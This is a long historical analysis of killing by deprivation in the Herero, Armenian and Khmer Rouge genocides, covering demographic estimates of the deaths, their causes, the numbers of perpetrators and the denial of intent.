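In Ta Pun, near Battambang, people had worked collectively and eaten in communal halls since 1973. When evacuees arrived in 1975, the Khmer Rouge moved everyone into makeshift shelters in the forest, with men and women in separate groups. A few old women looked after all the children. Officials demanded five tonnes of rice per hectare and added two growing cycles. Harvests rose dramatically, but people got only watery porridge and wondered where the rice was going. Superiors killed four group leaders for being too lenient, and their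 successors were afraid to be kind.

Kanteu Piir is about 40 km away, but its land is hillier and less productive, and the party asked less of it. Collective farming began there in 1976. The residents chose their own leaders, lived at home and ate with their families in the communal hall. They could keep gardens and gather food in the forest. A former village chief told Jacobs that he had given each family maize to take home, but never rice. He could bargain with the district officials because he had known them before the revolution.

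Jacobs argues that collective farming and rice deliveries made famine possible, but that more people died of it where the regime also broke up families. Relatives will steal or hide food for one another at great risk, which strangers seldom do. One woman recalled that her mother hid potatoes for her and her sister to collect whenever their children's unit was nearby. In Pneoe, another woman persuaded the cooperative chief not to send her elderly parents to a distant work site. Neither would have been possible if the families had been scattered across several districts.

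To test this, Jacobs compared four communes, using a database of mass graves in which investigators recorded whether the dead had been executed.

| Commune | Control of work and food | Control of family life | Remains found | Not executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veal | Strict | Strict | 9,100 | 8,000 |
| Pneoe | Strict | Moderate | 1,550 | 600 |
| Snao | Loose | Strict | 4,336 | 4,336 |
| Kanteu Piir | Loose | Loose | 15,700 | 0 |

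These figures are weak evidence of the pattern they appear to show. Jacobs measures the share of the dead who were not executed, because nobody knows how many people lived in each commune. A commune with a mild famine and no executions would therefore score 100 per cent, while one with a terrible famine and even more deaths by execution would score below half. The zero for Kanteu Piir is especially misleading because all the remains there came from a large prison that probably held people from the whole province, and Jacobs counts every prison death as an execution. The database also omits people whose relatives buried them individually.

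The effect of separating families is hard to isolate even in Snao, where officials separated them but did not enforce work quotas strictly. A woman from the same district told Jacobs that there was "less work but no food". If so, people could have starved whether or not they lived with their families. Veal had no fixed rice quota of its own, but its mobile groups worked in areas with the highest quotas in the country. Officials had also separated the workers' families, so it is difficult to tell whether the quotas or the separation did more harm.

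The interviews also have limits. Jacobs did them some forty years after the events, and she could ask only survivors how they had stayed alive. Near Phnom Penh, about half the commune chiefs refused permission, and some of those who agreed sent an official to listen. Her account of Kanteu Piir is also somewhat inconsistent, since evacuees join the community in one chapter but the regime sends none there in another.

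Research on other famines does not settle whether separating families increased deaths. Jacobs cites a study of the siege of Leningrad which found that families who stayed together did worse, because they competed for food and had to watch each other suffer. Cambodia may have differed because there was often still food outside the official ration, and relatives could help each other get it. Separation probably killed many people in Cambodia, as the deaths of Phareth's sisters suggest, but Jacobs's data cannot show how many.

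### Incompetence, ideology or punishment

The leaders knew little about farming, and their incompetence explains much of the shortage, but not why they stopped hungry people from catching fish. Enforcing the ban took effort and added hardly anything to the rice harvest. Poor weather explains even less, since floods and drought reduced harvests across the region in 1977 but none of Cambodia's neighbours had a famine.

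Jacobs also rejects the idea that the leaders did not know what was happening. Senior officials visited Veal and Kanteu Piir. In Veal, where people were starving, they removed local officials for being "too nice". Reports reaching Phnom Penh were often false, so the leaders may well have underestimated the famine. But Ieng Thirith saw some of it herself in 1976, and the party responded with arrests.

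Ideology accounts better for the ban on foraging. The leaders wanted to abolish private property, and a family that could feed itself from a garden depended less on the collective. They also believed that willpower could overcome almost any practical obstacle, so they took every failure as evidence of sabotage. But ideology alone cannot explain why Ta Pun and Kanteu Piir were so different, since the same party ruled both. Jacobs attributes much of the difference to rice. The party watched the productive areas more closely and took more from them, so people in the best rice-growing areas could go hungrier than people in the hills.

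Hatred of new people, whom one slogan compared to parasitic plants, made the famine worse for them. They often got smaller rations, harder work and worse housing. But the famine was not only a punishment for new people. In Veal, most villagers were "base people", peasants who had fed and supplied the communists during the civil war. The Khmer Rouge moved them out of the village to work in mobile groups and housed evacuees in their place. Jacobs thinks the need for labour kept some new people alive, because the party sent them to the rice fields of the Northwest instead of executing them.

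Bad planning reduced the food supply. Quotas, bans and the killing of lenient officials stopped almost everyone from making up the shortfall.

### How people got around the rules

This system needed constant supervision because Cambodian villagers lived among the food they were not allowed to eat, whereas in Syria a few gendarmes on the roads could keep deportees away from the towns. The party kept much of its army in the villages, used boys as spies and relied on neighbours to denounce each other.

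People evaded the rules. They foraged at night, traded hidden gold for rice and slipped away from work groups to see their families. A seamstress in a provincial town sent packets of food and medicine to her daughters with the messengers who delivered clothes to the work sites. In Snao, the first cooks in the communal kitchen stole extra food for people until stricter cooks replaced them.

Some higher officials were lenient too. By most accounts, people in the East ate better and faced fewer executions under its regional secretary, Sao Phim. The leadership distrusted his popularity and his links to the Vietnamese communists, and it purged the region. He shot himself when security officers were coming to arrest him. Open revolt was rare. One uprising, in Chi Kraeng near Siem Reap, failed and led to a purge of the North in 1977.

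Hardly anyone outside the party could have held its leaders responsible. The party did not publicly admit that it governed the country until September 1977, according to the Documentation Center of Cambodia's *Kampuchea China Economic Relations* (2026). Ordinary people knew their rulers only as Angkar, "the Organisation".

### The Vietnamese invasion and the relief effort

Vietnamese troops invaded in late 1978 and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. The cooperatives broke up, and people set off to look for their families. Many fled to Thailand. An American doctor in one of the refugee camps thought some of the boys were between 8 and 11, but they told him they were between 16 and 20.

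The 1979 rice crop was tiny because so many people were on the move at planting time. By one estimate, it was about 265,000 tonnes, some 80 per cent below a typical prewar harvest. Western media predicted up to 2.5 million deaths. Foreign governments and aid agencies sent food, but damaged roads and political disputes delayed deliveries. The new Vietnamese-backed government gave much of the food to its employees and to people returning to the towns, and little reached the countryside.

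Maggie Black, a historian of humanitarian aid, argues that foreign rice helped the farmers indirectly. Because the government could feed the towns with this rice, it suspended the usual grain tax in November 1979 and for both harvests of 1980, so farmers could keep everything they grew. They also had maize, cassava and bananas from their gardens, and they could fish again. The November harvest came to only about a third of what the country needed, but most people found enough to eat.

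DeFalco regards this as powerful evidence against the Khmer Rouge, since Cambodians could largely feed themselves once the state stopped interfering. However, the highest demographic estimates Heuveline cites put famine deaths in 1979 at around 500,000, though the historian Ben Kiernan considers this much too high. If that figure is right, freedom to fish and grow food saved far fewer people than DeFalco suggests. But the Khmer Rouge had left Cambodians without reserves, and many were already close to starvation when the regime fell.

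## How many died, and how many of them from deprivation

Nobody kept a full register of deaths in any of the three genocides. The German army counted the dead in its camps and the Khmer Rouge kept careful prison records, but neither recorded people who died beside a dry well or in a forest. Historians therefore work out the national tolls by subtracting the group's estimated size after the killing from its estimated size before, then correcting for births, migration and the deaths that would have happened anyway. The result is the number of excess deaths.

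An error in the population estimate from before or after a genocide makes the death toll wrong by the same amount. If a people had 70,000 members and a historian assumes 80,000, the toll comes out 10,000 too high, even if the count of survivors is accurate. Finding out how the victims died requires other evidence.

### The Herero

Nobody had taken a reliable census of the Herero when the war began. Germany had three officials in the colony in 1885 and began to build a real administration only in 1893. Zimmerer, in *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*, gives an estimate of 70,000 to 80,000 Herero for the late nineteenth century, while Governor Leutwein spoke of 60,000 to 70,000 in the first months of the war. Both figures could be right, because a cattle plague reached the colony in 1897, and the hunger and fever that followed killed many Herero.

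A German census in 1911 counted about 15,000 Herero. Subtracting them from an original population of 60,000 to 80,000 leaves 45,000 to 65,000 people missing. Some of the missing were still alive. About 1,000 may have reached Bechuanaland with Samuel Maharero, others had fled to Walvis Bay or north to Ovamboland, and the census takers presumably missed people in remote places. If these survivors numbered 5,000, which is a guess, the death toll was between 40,000 and 60,000.

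The share of the Herero who died is less uncertain than the number. It is 67 per cent if we use the smaller population estimate and allow for refugees, and 81 per cent if we use the larger estimate and make no allowance. Leutwein later complained that Germany had spent several hundred million marks on destroying the colony's cattle farming and two-thirds of its African workforce. His two-thirds matches the lower figure, but he was describing workers in the whole colony, not only the Herero.

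This calculation treats births and ordinary deaths between 1904 and 1911 as equal in number. If the Herero had few children in those years, as seems likely, it counts the shortfall in births as deaths.

### The Armenians

Talat's 1917 survey provides much better figures for the Armenians. In the raw data, 841,161 of about 1.03 million people are missing, but according to a note on the report's first page, both the pre-war and the 1917 figures are too low. The note raises the pre-war population from about 1.25 million, the official count of Apostolic and Catholic Armenians, to 1.5 million. It also adds 30 per cent to the 284,157 Armenians still in the empire, giving 350,000 to 400,000. By these adjusted figures, Sarafian writes, about 1.15 million people, or 77 per cent, had disappeared.

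The corrections are round numbers, and nobody can check how Talat's officials chose them. The note also leaves Protestants out of the pre-war population but probably includes them among the survivors, which would make the loss look slightly smaller. Still, a minister who had ordered the deportations had little reason to exaggerate their results in a private document. Of more than a million deportees, his officials found only about 60,000 in the official resettlement zone and 50,000 along the routes to it.

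The number of dead is the number missing minus those who escaped from the empire and the women and children, possibly hundreds of thousands, who lived on in Muslim households. The pre-war population is also uncertain, since the Armenian delegation at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference put it at about 2 million. The table shows how much these two uncertainties affect the number of dead, assuming that 375,000 Armenians remained in the empire and that 150,000 escaped, as Sarafian estimates.

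| Pre-war population | Deaths if 100,000 more lived in Muslim households | Deaths if 300,000 more did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 875,000 (58%) | 675,000 (45%) |
| 2 million | 1,375,000 (69%) | 1,175,000 (59%) |

Most published estimates fall within this range. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum gives at least 664,000 deaths and possibly as many as 1.2 million. Arnold Toynbee, who edited Bryce's collection, estimated about 600,000 in 1916, too early to include many of that year's deaths in Syria. Armenian organisations usually give 1.5 million. That figure would require a pre-war population of about 2 million and very few survivors in Muslim households, unless it also includes people who died after 1917.

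### Cambodia

Cambodia's last census before the Khmer Rouge took power was in 1962, and its next was not until 1998. Earlier researchers used a single best guess for each missing number, and their estimates of the death toll ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The lowest came from the historian Michael Vickery, who combined a low population estimate for 1975 with a high one for 1981, so fewer people seemed to be missing. The highest came from the Vietnamese-backed government, which added up reports from all over the country without removing duplicates, so a man reported dead by three sisters could be counted three times.

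Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, started from an equation that has to hold for any population:

excess deaths = population at the start − population at the end + births − normal deaths + immigrants − emigrants

Normal deaths are those he would have expected if the Khmer Rouge had never taken power. He estimated the starting population by projecting the 1962 census forward to 17 April 1975, the day Phnom Penh fell. He estimated the final population by working backwards from the 1998 census to 7 January 1979. He made these estimates separately for each sex and five-year age group.

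Heuveline identified 47 uncertain inputs and gave each a range of possible values. For example, he let the number of excess deaths in the civil war be anything from 50,000 to 250,000, with every value equally likely. For the famine after the regime fell, he used a bell curve centred on 150,000. A computer drew values at random to produce 100 possible populations for 1975 and 100 for 1979. It then paired every 1975 population with every 1979 population, drew new inputs for the Khmer Rouge years for each pair, and calculated a death toll for each of the 10,000 pairs.

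The median across the simulations was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of the people at risk, including children born under the regime. In 95 per cent of the simulations, the toll was between 1.2 and 2.8 million. Life expectancy at birth fell to about 17 years for females and 8 for males.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the starting population. In the simulations, it ranges widely, from 7.62 to 8.75 million, because the nearest census was taken thirteen years earlier, before the civil war. The range for January 1979 is only half as wide, from 6.10 to 6.64 million. Based on the middle values, the population fell by about 1.7 million. The death toll is higher than that fall because births exceeded normal deaths and net emigration combined.

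The death toll falls between 1.5 and 2.25 million in 69 per cent of Heuveline's simulations. Only 60 per cent fall between one and two million, the wider range that writers often give for the number of people the Khmer Rouge killed. Tolls below one million and tolls above three million each occur in fewer than one simulation in a hundred. These percentages depend on the ranges Heuveline chose for his inputs, which he admits involved some judgement. His manuscript called the result a confidence interval, but the abstract of the published article sensibly uses "simulation interval" instead.

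All these figures count deaths only up to the day the regime fell. Adding 150,000 deaths from the later famine would raise the median to about 2.05 million.

### How age and sex reveal violence

In most populations, the risk of dying is high at birth, falls until shortly before puberty and then rises with age. Hunger and disease raise the risk at every age but mostly preserve this pattern. Executions and battles kill mainly adults, especially men. Heuveline showed in his 2001 chapter that the age pattern of male deaths in Cambodia in the 1970s looked nothing like the normal one.

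He used this difference to separate the causes. He took model death rates for populations with very high natural mortality and raised them until they accounted for every excess death in one age group of women. Those rates still left many deaths unexplained in the other groups, particularly among men, and he attributed these to violence. The 2015 simulations gave a median of 1.09 million violent deaths, with a 95 per cent range of 0.73 to 1.46 million. The table subtracts his medians for violent deaths from those for all excess deaths.

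| | Excess deaths | Violent | Not violent | Share not violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and boys | 1,270,000 | 884,000 | 386,000 | 30% |
| Women and girls | 631,000 | 205,000 | 426,000 | 68% |
| Everyone | 1,902,000 | 1,090,000 | 812,000 | 43% |

Deprivation therefore caused about two-thirds of the excess deaths among women and girls but less than a third among men and boys. Similar numbers of males and females died non-violently, so deaths counted as violent make up nearly all of the difference between the male and female tolls.

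Heuveline's method may overcount violent deaths. Spears and colleagues found that women outlive men in most famines, and the Khmer Rouge may have given men the heaviest work. If more men starved than the model predicts, the method would count some of them as victims of violence. Heuveline also errs in the other direction by assuming that no women were killed in the age group he used to set the level of non-violent mortality. He suspects that his figure for violent deaths is, if anything, too low. That figure includes soldiers who died fighting Vietnam and people killed by mines, so not all of these deaths were direct killings by the regime.

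The World Bank economist Damien de Walque (2004), in *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia*, found a similar pattern in different data. He used a national survey from 2000 in which 15,557 women gave details of 78,852 brothers and sisters, including when any had died. Of the siblings aged 15 to 34 in 1975, 12 to 14 per cent died between 1975 and 1979. The figure was about 6 per cent for those aged 5 to 14, and 10 per cent for children born in the 1970s.

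If hunger and disease had been the only causes, small children should have died at a higher rate than young adults. Among adults, men were much more likely to die than women. In the late 1950s, women aged 15 to 40 had been more likely to die than men of the same age, because so many women died in childbirth. People from urban families and men whose sisters had attended secondary school also died at higher rates.

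De Walque does not calculate how many deaths were violent. Fewer than one in ten of the siblings died in those five years, less than half of Heuveline's 21 per cent. He warns that his death rates are too low, because the survey could include a family only if at least one sister was still alive in 2000, and deaths tended to cluster in families. The Khmer Rouge sometimes executed whole families, so the survey probably misses violent deaths more often than other deaths.

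### Surveys, graves and the tribunal's experts

Survivors' accounts of how their relatives died give a similar split. Marek Sliwinski surveyed survivors in France, Thailand and Cambodia between 1989 and 1991, and they attributed 37.5 per cent of the deaths to execution and 35.4 per cent to famine. Another 12.5 per cent of the people presumed or known to be dead were still missing. In 2001 Heuveline thought that the regime had probably executed most of the missing, which would make about half of the deaths violent. In 2015 he attributed fewer of the missing to violence, which lowered the violent share to 39 to 45 per cent.

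Mass graves suggest a similar number of violent deaths. By 2004 the Documentation Center of Cambodia had located 20,442 grave pits and estimated that they held 1.11 million bodies. At most sites, local witnesses said that security forces had killed the victims. But forensic scientists examined only a small fraction of the graves, and researchers disagree about whether some hold people who died of hunger or disease.

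An article in The Phnom Penh Post argued that if executions made up only 31 per cent of the deaths, the graves' evidence of a little over one million executions would mean that 3.3 million people had died. The arithmetic is correct, but it combines a percentage from one kind of evidence with a body count from another. Heuveline's simulations make a toll that high very unlikely. More plausibly, executions made up more than 31 per cent of the deaths, or some of the bodies are those of people who starved.

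The Cambodian–UN tribunal commissioned a study from the demographic experts Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam. According to The Cambodia Daily's *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR*, Tabeau compared figures from twelve sources and concluded that between 1.747 and 2.2 million people had most likely died. *KRT releases demographic survey results* (O'Toole 2010) reported that the study attributed 800,000 to 1.3 million of these deaths to violence. By these figures, violence caused roughly half of the deaths (46 per cent using the two low figures and 59 per cent using the two high ones). The study does not independently confirm Heuveline's results, because its sources included his earlier work.

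In its summary of the finding, Type Investigations (2012) reported that up to half of the victims, or 1.3 million people, were executed outright. But 1.3 million is half of 2.6 million, which is more than the experts' highest estimate of the death toll. The experts also counted all violent deaths, not only executions.

The experts found that about 19 per cent of the Khmer died, compared with 36 per cent of the Chams and nearly all the Vietnamese still in the country. Hunger was widespread among the Khmer too, so executions probably explain much of the difference.

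Estimates of violent deaths have risen greatly since the regime fell. In 1981 the demographer Ea Meng Try called any figure above 120,000 "totally unrealistic", but the lowest result in Heuveline's 10,000 simulations was 377,000 violent deaths. The best-supported estimate is now that deprivation, including disease and exhaustion as well as hunger, caused about half of all the deaths, or 40 to 60 per cent.

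### Causes of death among the Herero and Armenians

Nobody has been able to divide the Herero deaths in this way. The 1911 census came seven years after the flight into the Omaheke, and no reliable earlier census exists to compare it with by age and sex. Around 6,000 Herero died in the army's camps, mostly of cold, hunger and disease. Well over 30,000 others died in the desert, in the bush and in the fighting, and only scattered eyewitness reports exist for these deaths.

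Deprivation was still probably the main cause. German troops and settlers would have had to kill 20,000 people directly to account for half of even the lowest estimated toll, but Trotha's columns seldom caught up with large groups of Herero after Ohamakari. Soldiers did shoot stragglers, and nobody recorded how many, so the share who died from deprivation can't be given as a reliable percentage.

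The Armenian deaths are even harder to divide by cause, because massacre and deprivation both killed very large numbers of people. In Bitlis province, soldiers and irregulars massacred much of the Armenian population near their homes. In 1917, Talat's officials found only 1,061 of the province's 114,704 Armenians anywhere. In the Syrian camps, hunger and disease killed tens of thousands before the massacres of 1916 began. Estimates of the deaths in those massacres range from tens of thousands to more than 200,000, a gap wide enough to change the overall split considerably.

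Age and sex give only weak evidence of how people died. In June 1917, officials in the northern province of Kastamonu counted 188 Armenians from other provinces, of whom 85 per cent were women. This fits the many reports that perpetrators killed the men first, but the group was small and the army had also conscripted many men. Direct killing was probably the main cause of death for Armenian men. Deprivation may have been the main cause for women and children, but nobody has counted their deaths.

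Deprivation therefore probably killed most of the Herero victims and about half of the Cambodian victims. The evidence does not show whether it killed more Armenians than massacre did.

| Genocide | Deaths | Share of the group killed | Share of deaths from deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herero | About 40,000–65,000 | 67–81% | Unknown, probably most |
| Armenians | About 0.7–1.4 million | 45–69% | Unknown |
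| Cambodia | 1.2–2.8 million (median 1.9 million) | 13–30% (median 21%) | About half |

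## How many perpetrators the killing took

Many Herero died of thirst with no German soldier nearby, so the army can look very small beside the number of dead. The number of perpetrators depends on who is counted. The narrowest count includes only the people present, such as the patrols in the Omaheke, the gendarmes walking beside a convoy or the officials of a Cambodian cooperative. A wider count adds the armed force that had defeated the victims and could return if they resisted. The widest also includes the dockers, drivers, railwaymen and clerks who kept that force going, and the neighbours who joined in for loot.

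### The German army in South West Africa

Germany had 766 soldiers in the colony before the war, and another 14,000 followed, according to the online collection German History in Documents and Images. Barely 2,000 of these soldiers attacked some 60,000 Herero, of whom 6,000 were warriors, at the Waterberg, according to Bayer (1907), *Der Krieg in Südwestafrika und seine Bedeutung für die Entwickelung der Kolonie*, a lecture he gave in 52 German towns. The columns started 20 to 30 km apart, in thorn bush where a man could see 150 metres at most. Large groups of Herero could slip past a few hundred metres away while a column was winning its own fight. Bayer had been a staff officer in the campaign and was explaining why so many Herero had escaped, so he had a reason to make the force sound small.

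Kalb quotes a German newspaper that expected 7,000 German soldiers to be in the colony soon after July 1904. If both figures are about right, fewer than a third of the soldiers took part in the attack. The rest were presumably guarding the railway and the towns, escorting wagons, in hospital or still on their way.

The army also needed many animals. A press cable from Berlin in January 1905, reprinted in Papers Past's *Germany's African Colonies*, reported that the expedition had so far used 11,000 men and 9,937 horses. By May 1907 the army had used 30,962 horses and 33,844 mules, more than four animals for every soldier Germany had sent. Most of the army's supplies had to come by ship, and in the autumn of 1904 about 1,200 people were unloading cargo at Swakopmund, roughly half of them Kru, West African boatmen who worked in the surf. Later, Herero prisoners who had survived the desert did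 much of this work, unloading supplies for the army's next campaign.

Africans also fought on the German side. The Nama supported the Germans until October 1904, as Eckl and colleagues point out, so German History in Documents and Images is mistaken in saying that they fought beside the Herero at the Waterberg. The army's official history, *Die Kämpfe der deutschen Truppen in Südwestafrika* (Großer Generalstab, 1906), describes Nama scouts riding far ahead of the German column on 13 August. They found the trail of the fleeing Herero, attacked one group and searched for water. The main column could not keep up. At its camp that evening each squad got barely one cooking pot of water, the oxen got none, and Trotha broke off the chase during the night.

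Bayer put the cost of the war at 300 to 400 million marks. He thought a fiftieth of that, 6 to 8 million, would have paid for a garrison large enough to deter the rising. The January 1905 cable gives the cost up to then as two million pounds, or about 41 million marks. That figure probably leaves out bills that had not yet come in, but Germany seems to have spent most of the money after the flight into the Omaheke, mainly on fighting the Nama. Their best-known leader, Hendrik Witbooi, had perhaps 1,500 warriors. Most of the war's victims were Herero, but the army spent far more on fighting the Nama, a much smaller people, because they avoided large battles.

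Bayer counted 736 soldiers killed in action and 724 dead of disease by the autumn of 1906, together about a tenth of the men Germany had sent.

### Herero deaths per soldier

The previous section's estimates imply that 40,000 to 60,000 Herero died, about 6,000 of them in the camps. That leaves 34,000 to 54,000 who died in the desert, in the bush or in the fighting. The table divides these two figures by four counts of German soldiers.

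| Soldiers counted | Number | Deaths per soldier, lower toll | Deaths per soldier, higher toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers at the Waterberg | 2,000 | 17 | 27 |
| Expected in the colony, summer 1904 | 7,000 | 5 | 8 |
| Employed by January 1905 | 11,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Garrison and all reinforcements | 14,800 | 2 | 4 |

The estimate ranges from 27 deaths per soldier to 2, mostly depending on which soldiers are counted. The two middle rows are the fairest, because the 2,000 attackers could not have reached the Waterberg or stayed in the field without the men supporting them, and many of the 14,800 came only to fight the Nama. Adding the 1,200 harbour workers barely changes the result, but nobody seems to have counted the ox-drivers, railway workers and African auxiliaries, so even three to eight deaths per soldier is probably too high.

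Germany would then have had about one soldier in the colony for every nine to eleven Herero, including children. That is a large force relative to the Herero population, though a small one for the size of the territory.

Bayer claimed that the work needed fewer men once the Herero had fled, and that Trotha could return to Windhoek in October because smaller forces were enough to round up the fugitive bands. Estorff, who commanded troops in the Omaheke, recalled instead that the operation went on tying down "strong military forces" in "a thankless task" (quoted in Zimmerer, *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*). Estorff's account is more convincing, since the chief of the General Staff also thought that Trotha lacked the power to carry out his plan. Bayer was right that the army could send some troops south, but those who remained still could not close off the edge of the desert.

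### Ottoman escorts, convicts and villagers

Nobody has a reliable total for the people who guarded, robbed or attacked the Armenian convoys. In the best-documented escort, seventy policemen left Harput with 3,000 deportees, or one for every 43. At that rate, the 21,446 people the government counted as deported from the central district of Sivas would have needed about 500 guards, or fewer if some returned to escort another convoy.

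At the same rate, a million deportees would have needed about 23,000 guards if they had all marched at once. But the convoys left over several months, and one escort often handed over to another along the road. If each guard served with five convoys, fewer than 5,000 men could have guarded them all. This is only an illustration, since escorts varied and some deportees travelled by train, but it shows how few gendarmes the state may have needed on the roads. It is better evidence for the claim about small forces than anything in the Herero campaign.

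The escorts were only some of the perpetrators. The Special Organization had taken in more than 10,000 convicts, besides its officers and other recruits. Local people who joined the attacks far outnumbered the guards. Fourteen convoys left Sivas, one a day. By the government's count, each had about 1,500 people, and at the Harput rate it would have had about 36 guards. When such a convoy camped at Hasançelebi, up to a thousand villagers came to rob it, which would be nearly thirty for each guard.

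The government did not have to pay these villagers, because they got the deportees' property instead. Using villagers meant it needed less money and fewer trained men, but many people still took part.

The wide count also includes the policemen who arrested the men beforehand, the soldiers who killed Armenian conscripts, the governors who cleared their provinces of Armenians and the clerks who sent the governors' telegrams. These people certainly numbered in the tens of thousands. A single ratio for the whole empire would therefore be a guess. It would also show little about deprivation, because massacres killed so many of the victims.

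The camps in Syria needed even fewer officials than the marches. At Meskeneh, a director and four deputies controlled more than 10,000 people, partly by recruiting guards from among the deportees.

### A cadre in every cooperative

The Khmer Rouge needed personnel throughout the country. Histories of the regime commonly put its army at around 70,000 soldiers when it took Phnom Penh, and the party at fewer than 20,000 members. Cambodia had nearly eight million people, so there was one soldier for about every 110 civilians and at most one party member for every 400. The escort from Harput had more than twice as many men per deportee as the Khmer Rouge had soldiers per civilian.

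Neither figure covers most of the people who enforced the hunger by locking up the rice, running the kitchens, leading the work groups and searching the houses for pots. According to Jacobs, the leadership chose the policies but left local officials to carry them out, which is one reason conditions varied so much. If a cooperative of 1,000 people needed ten such supervisors, the whole country would have needed 80,000, more than the army had. Ten is a guess, but two or three people probably could not have watched a thousand who were looking for food at night.

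Heuveline's median estimate of 812,000 non-violent excess deaths is about 12 deaths per soldier. Including the 80,000 supervisors lowers the ratio to about 5 per person, within the range for the Herero. The similarity means little, because the soldiers in Cambodia also guarded the borders and carried out executions, and many of the supervisors were hungry villagers who had little choice.

The purges also removed officials, and the regime had to replace each one. The party could recruit village spies and informers with little effort because it controlled the food and could kill anyone who refused, but it relied on the officials and soldiers already in place to do both.

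### What had to be true first

A few armed men could keep people from food or water only after others had put those people in a weak position. The Herero were not yet in that position in April 1904. At Onganjira, about 850 German soldiers and their African auxiliaries attacked some 3,000 Herero with rifles. The Herero charged several times, in places to within 20 or 30 paces of the German rifles, before the attackers drove them out of their trenches. Four days later, at Oviumbo, the Herero attacked from three sides. Bayer wrote that the Germans could have gained ground there but could not have broken the Herero's power to resist, so they stopped and sent for reinforcements.

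Even in August, with far more troops in the colony, the outcome was uncertain in places. On the day of the battle, the Herero surrounded some 150 infantrymen under Major von der Heyde for hours, and 23 of the men were killed or wounded. The Großer Generalstab dates the collapse of the Herero's resistance to that day's fighting. They fled so hastily that they left behind packed ox-wagons and people too old or ill to walk. After that, small patrols could frighten groups that might have destroyed them in April.

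The Ottoman government did not have to defeat most Armenians in battle because it had already conscripted or arrested so many of the men. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge fought a civil war for five years before they could empty the towns. A count of perpetrators that starts when the hunger began leaves out the people who carried out the earlier conscription, arrests and fighting.

The perpetrators also had to hold the territory. In January 1904 most of Germany's small garrison was in the south of the colony, and within days the Herero had occupied all of the centre except the military posts. The settlers and soldiers in those posts were then cut off from supplies. Armenians found shelter in Dersim, where the Ottoman government was weak, and Cambodians could look for food again once Vietnamese troops had driven out the Khmer Rouge.

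Closing the exits took troops as well. In May 1904, three months before the battle, Estorff marched north-east to block the way to British territory. Bayer explained that the army wanted to defeat the Herero and would not let them slip over the border unpunished. Later, lack of water blocked much of the escape, because people could survive on so few routes. A handful of guards was not enough where another route existed, and Herero prisoners at Swakopmund escaped to Walvis Bay, just down the coast.

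Dryness alone did not let a small force destroy people who could still move and fight. The Nama faced the same army in the same dry colony as the Herero, and the Germans occupied waterholes against them too. But the Nama had seen how hard it was for the Germans to pursue the Herero, as Zimmerer explains. They avoided a large battle and fought as guerrillas in country they knew better than the Germans did, which kept large German forces busy for years. Kalb's *Expanding War and Death* describes a German column that took more than 700 camels into the Kalahari in March 1908, a year after the official end of the war, to catch the Nama leader Simon Kooper. The column killed 58 of his people, including women and children, but Kooper had already left.

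The last condition was that no outsiders came to the victims' aid in time. In South West Africa, some outsiders helped the perpetrators. British colonial police captured the guerrilla leader Jakob Morenga in May 1906, and the Germans later relied on the Cape Colony to kill him. The Khmer Rouge expelled the foreign aid workers, and the Ottoman authorities drove much of the Aleppo relief network underground.

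### What deprivation saved

The cases do not show that deprivation takes less work than massacre. Suppose that only Bayer's 2,000 men drove the Herero into the Omaheke and kept them there, from the battle on 11 August until 9 December, when Trotha learned that Berlin had overruled him. They would have served 240,000 days in total, or four to seven days for each Herero who died outside the camps. This estimate understates the work involved because it leaves out everyone who supplied the soldiers and counts Herero who died in earlier fighting.

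At Ras al-Ayn in 1916, by contrast, fewer than 300 Chechen men and boys massacred about 12,000 Armenians in a month, according to Kaiser. That is less than one day of one person's work per death, though the figure leaves out the guards who led the victims to the river. The Armenians were already unarmed, hungry and gathered in one place. Once people are that helpless, killing them directly takes very few perpetrators, and starving them may take more because somebody has to guard them for weeks.

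Deprivation saved manpower when the victims were out of reach. To shoot all the Herero in the Omaheke, Trotha's army would have had to find each scattered group. Far fewer soldiers could hold the known waterholes and so endanger people they never found. The saving was largest where the land offered nothing to eat or drink. In a Cambodian village, food was close by, so the regime needed supervisors to keep people from it.

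Deprivation also reduced the number of people who had to be willing to kill. A Kru boatman who brought fodder ashore at Swakopmund, or a cook who ladled out gruel in Snao, never had to strike anyone. Even Estorff, who objected, kept leading his troops through the Omaheke. More people will drive a wagon or lock a storehouse than will shoot a child, so a regime can draw on many more helpers if most of the work looks like an ordinary job.

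Killing by deprivation still needed helpers, and some of them could stop it, as Faik Ali did in Kütahya when he refused to deport the province's 4,000 Armenians.

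## Intent, denial and the law

A denial of killing by deprivation can consist largely of true statements. When a woman dies of dysentery after three months of thin gruel, the official who sent her village's rice to the port and the cook who served whatever was in the pot can both truthfully say that they never touched her. The official never even met her. Floods, malaria or a thieving subordinate may also have played a part. Investigators have much less evidence to work with than after a shooting, when they can look for the bullet, the man who fired it and the officer who gave the order.

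### Aim, accepted cost and side effect

Deaths from deprivation may be the aim of a policy. Officials may also foresee them and accept them as a consequence of pursuing another goal, such as rice exports, or they may not notice them. The victims die in the same way in each case, so historians and judges have to look at how officials react to news of the deaths and to survivors.

Someone who wants a group dead will try to kill any survivors. The massacres at Ras al-Ayn in 1916 fit this pattern, since the killers went on to murder even the farmhands and builders. The Khmer Rouge leaders, by contrast, needed most villagers alive to grow rice. But they accepted the deaths, because they kept the quotas after learning of the hunger, whereas officials who had simply failed to notice it would have changed course when they found out.

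Officials' state of mind can change. The deaths on Shark Island may at first have resulted partly from neglect. But when the colonial government asked for the prisoners back after Estorff had moved them off the island, it knew how many had died there.

### Flight, resettlement and sabotage

At first, Germans saw little to deny in their treatment of the Herero. Zimmerer notes that memoirs, novels and official reports described it openly. Denial became important after the First World War, when the victors criticised Germany's colonial record at Versailles and many Germans rejected the charge as the "colonial guilt lie". Yet the General Staff's proud account of 1906 had already blamed the desert for the deaths, calling the Herero "victims of the nature of their own country".

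Later apologists claimed that the Herero chose to go into the Omaheke. This is partly true, since they broke out to the east against Trotha's wishes, but they were running from an army with artillery. Their decision on the night of 11 August also cannot explain why they were still in the sandveld in October. By then some were trying to get back, and Trotha had set up a cordon to stop them.

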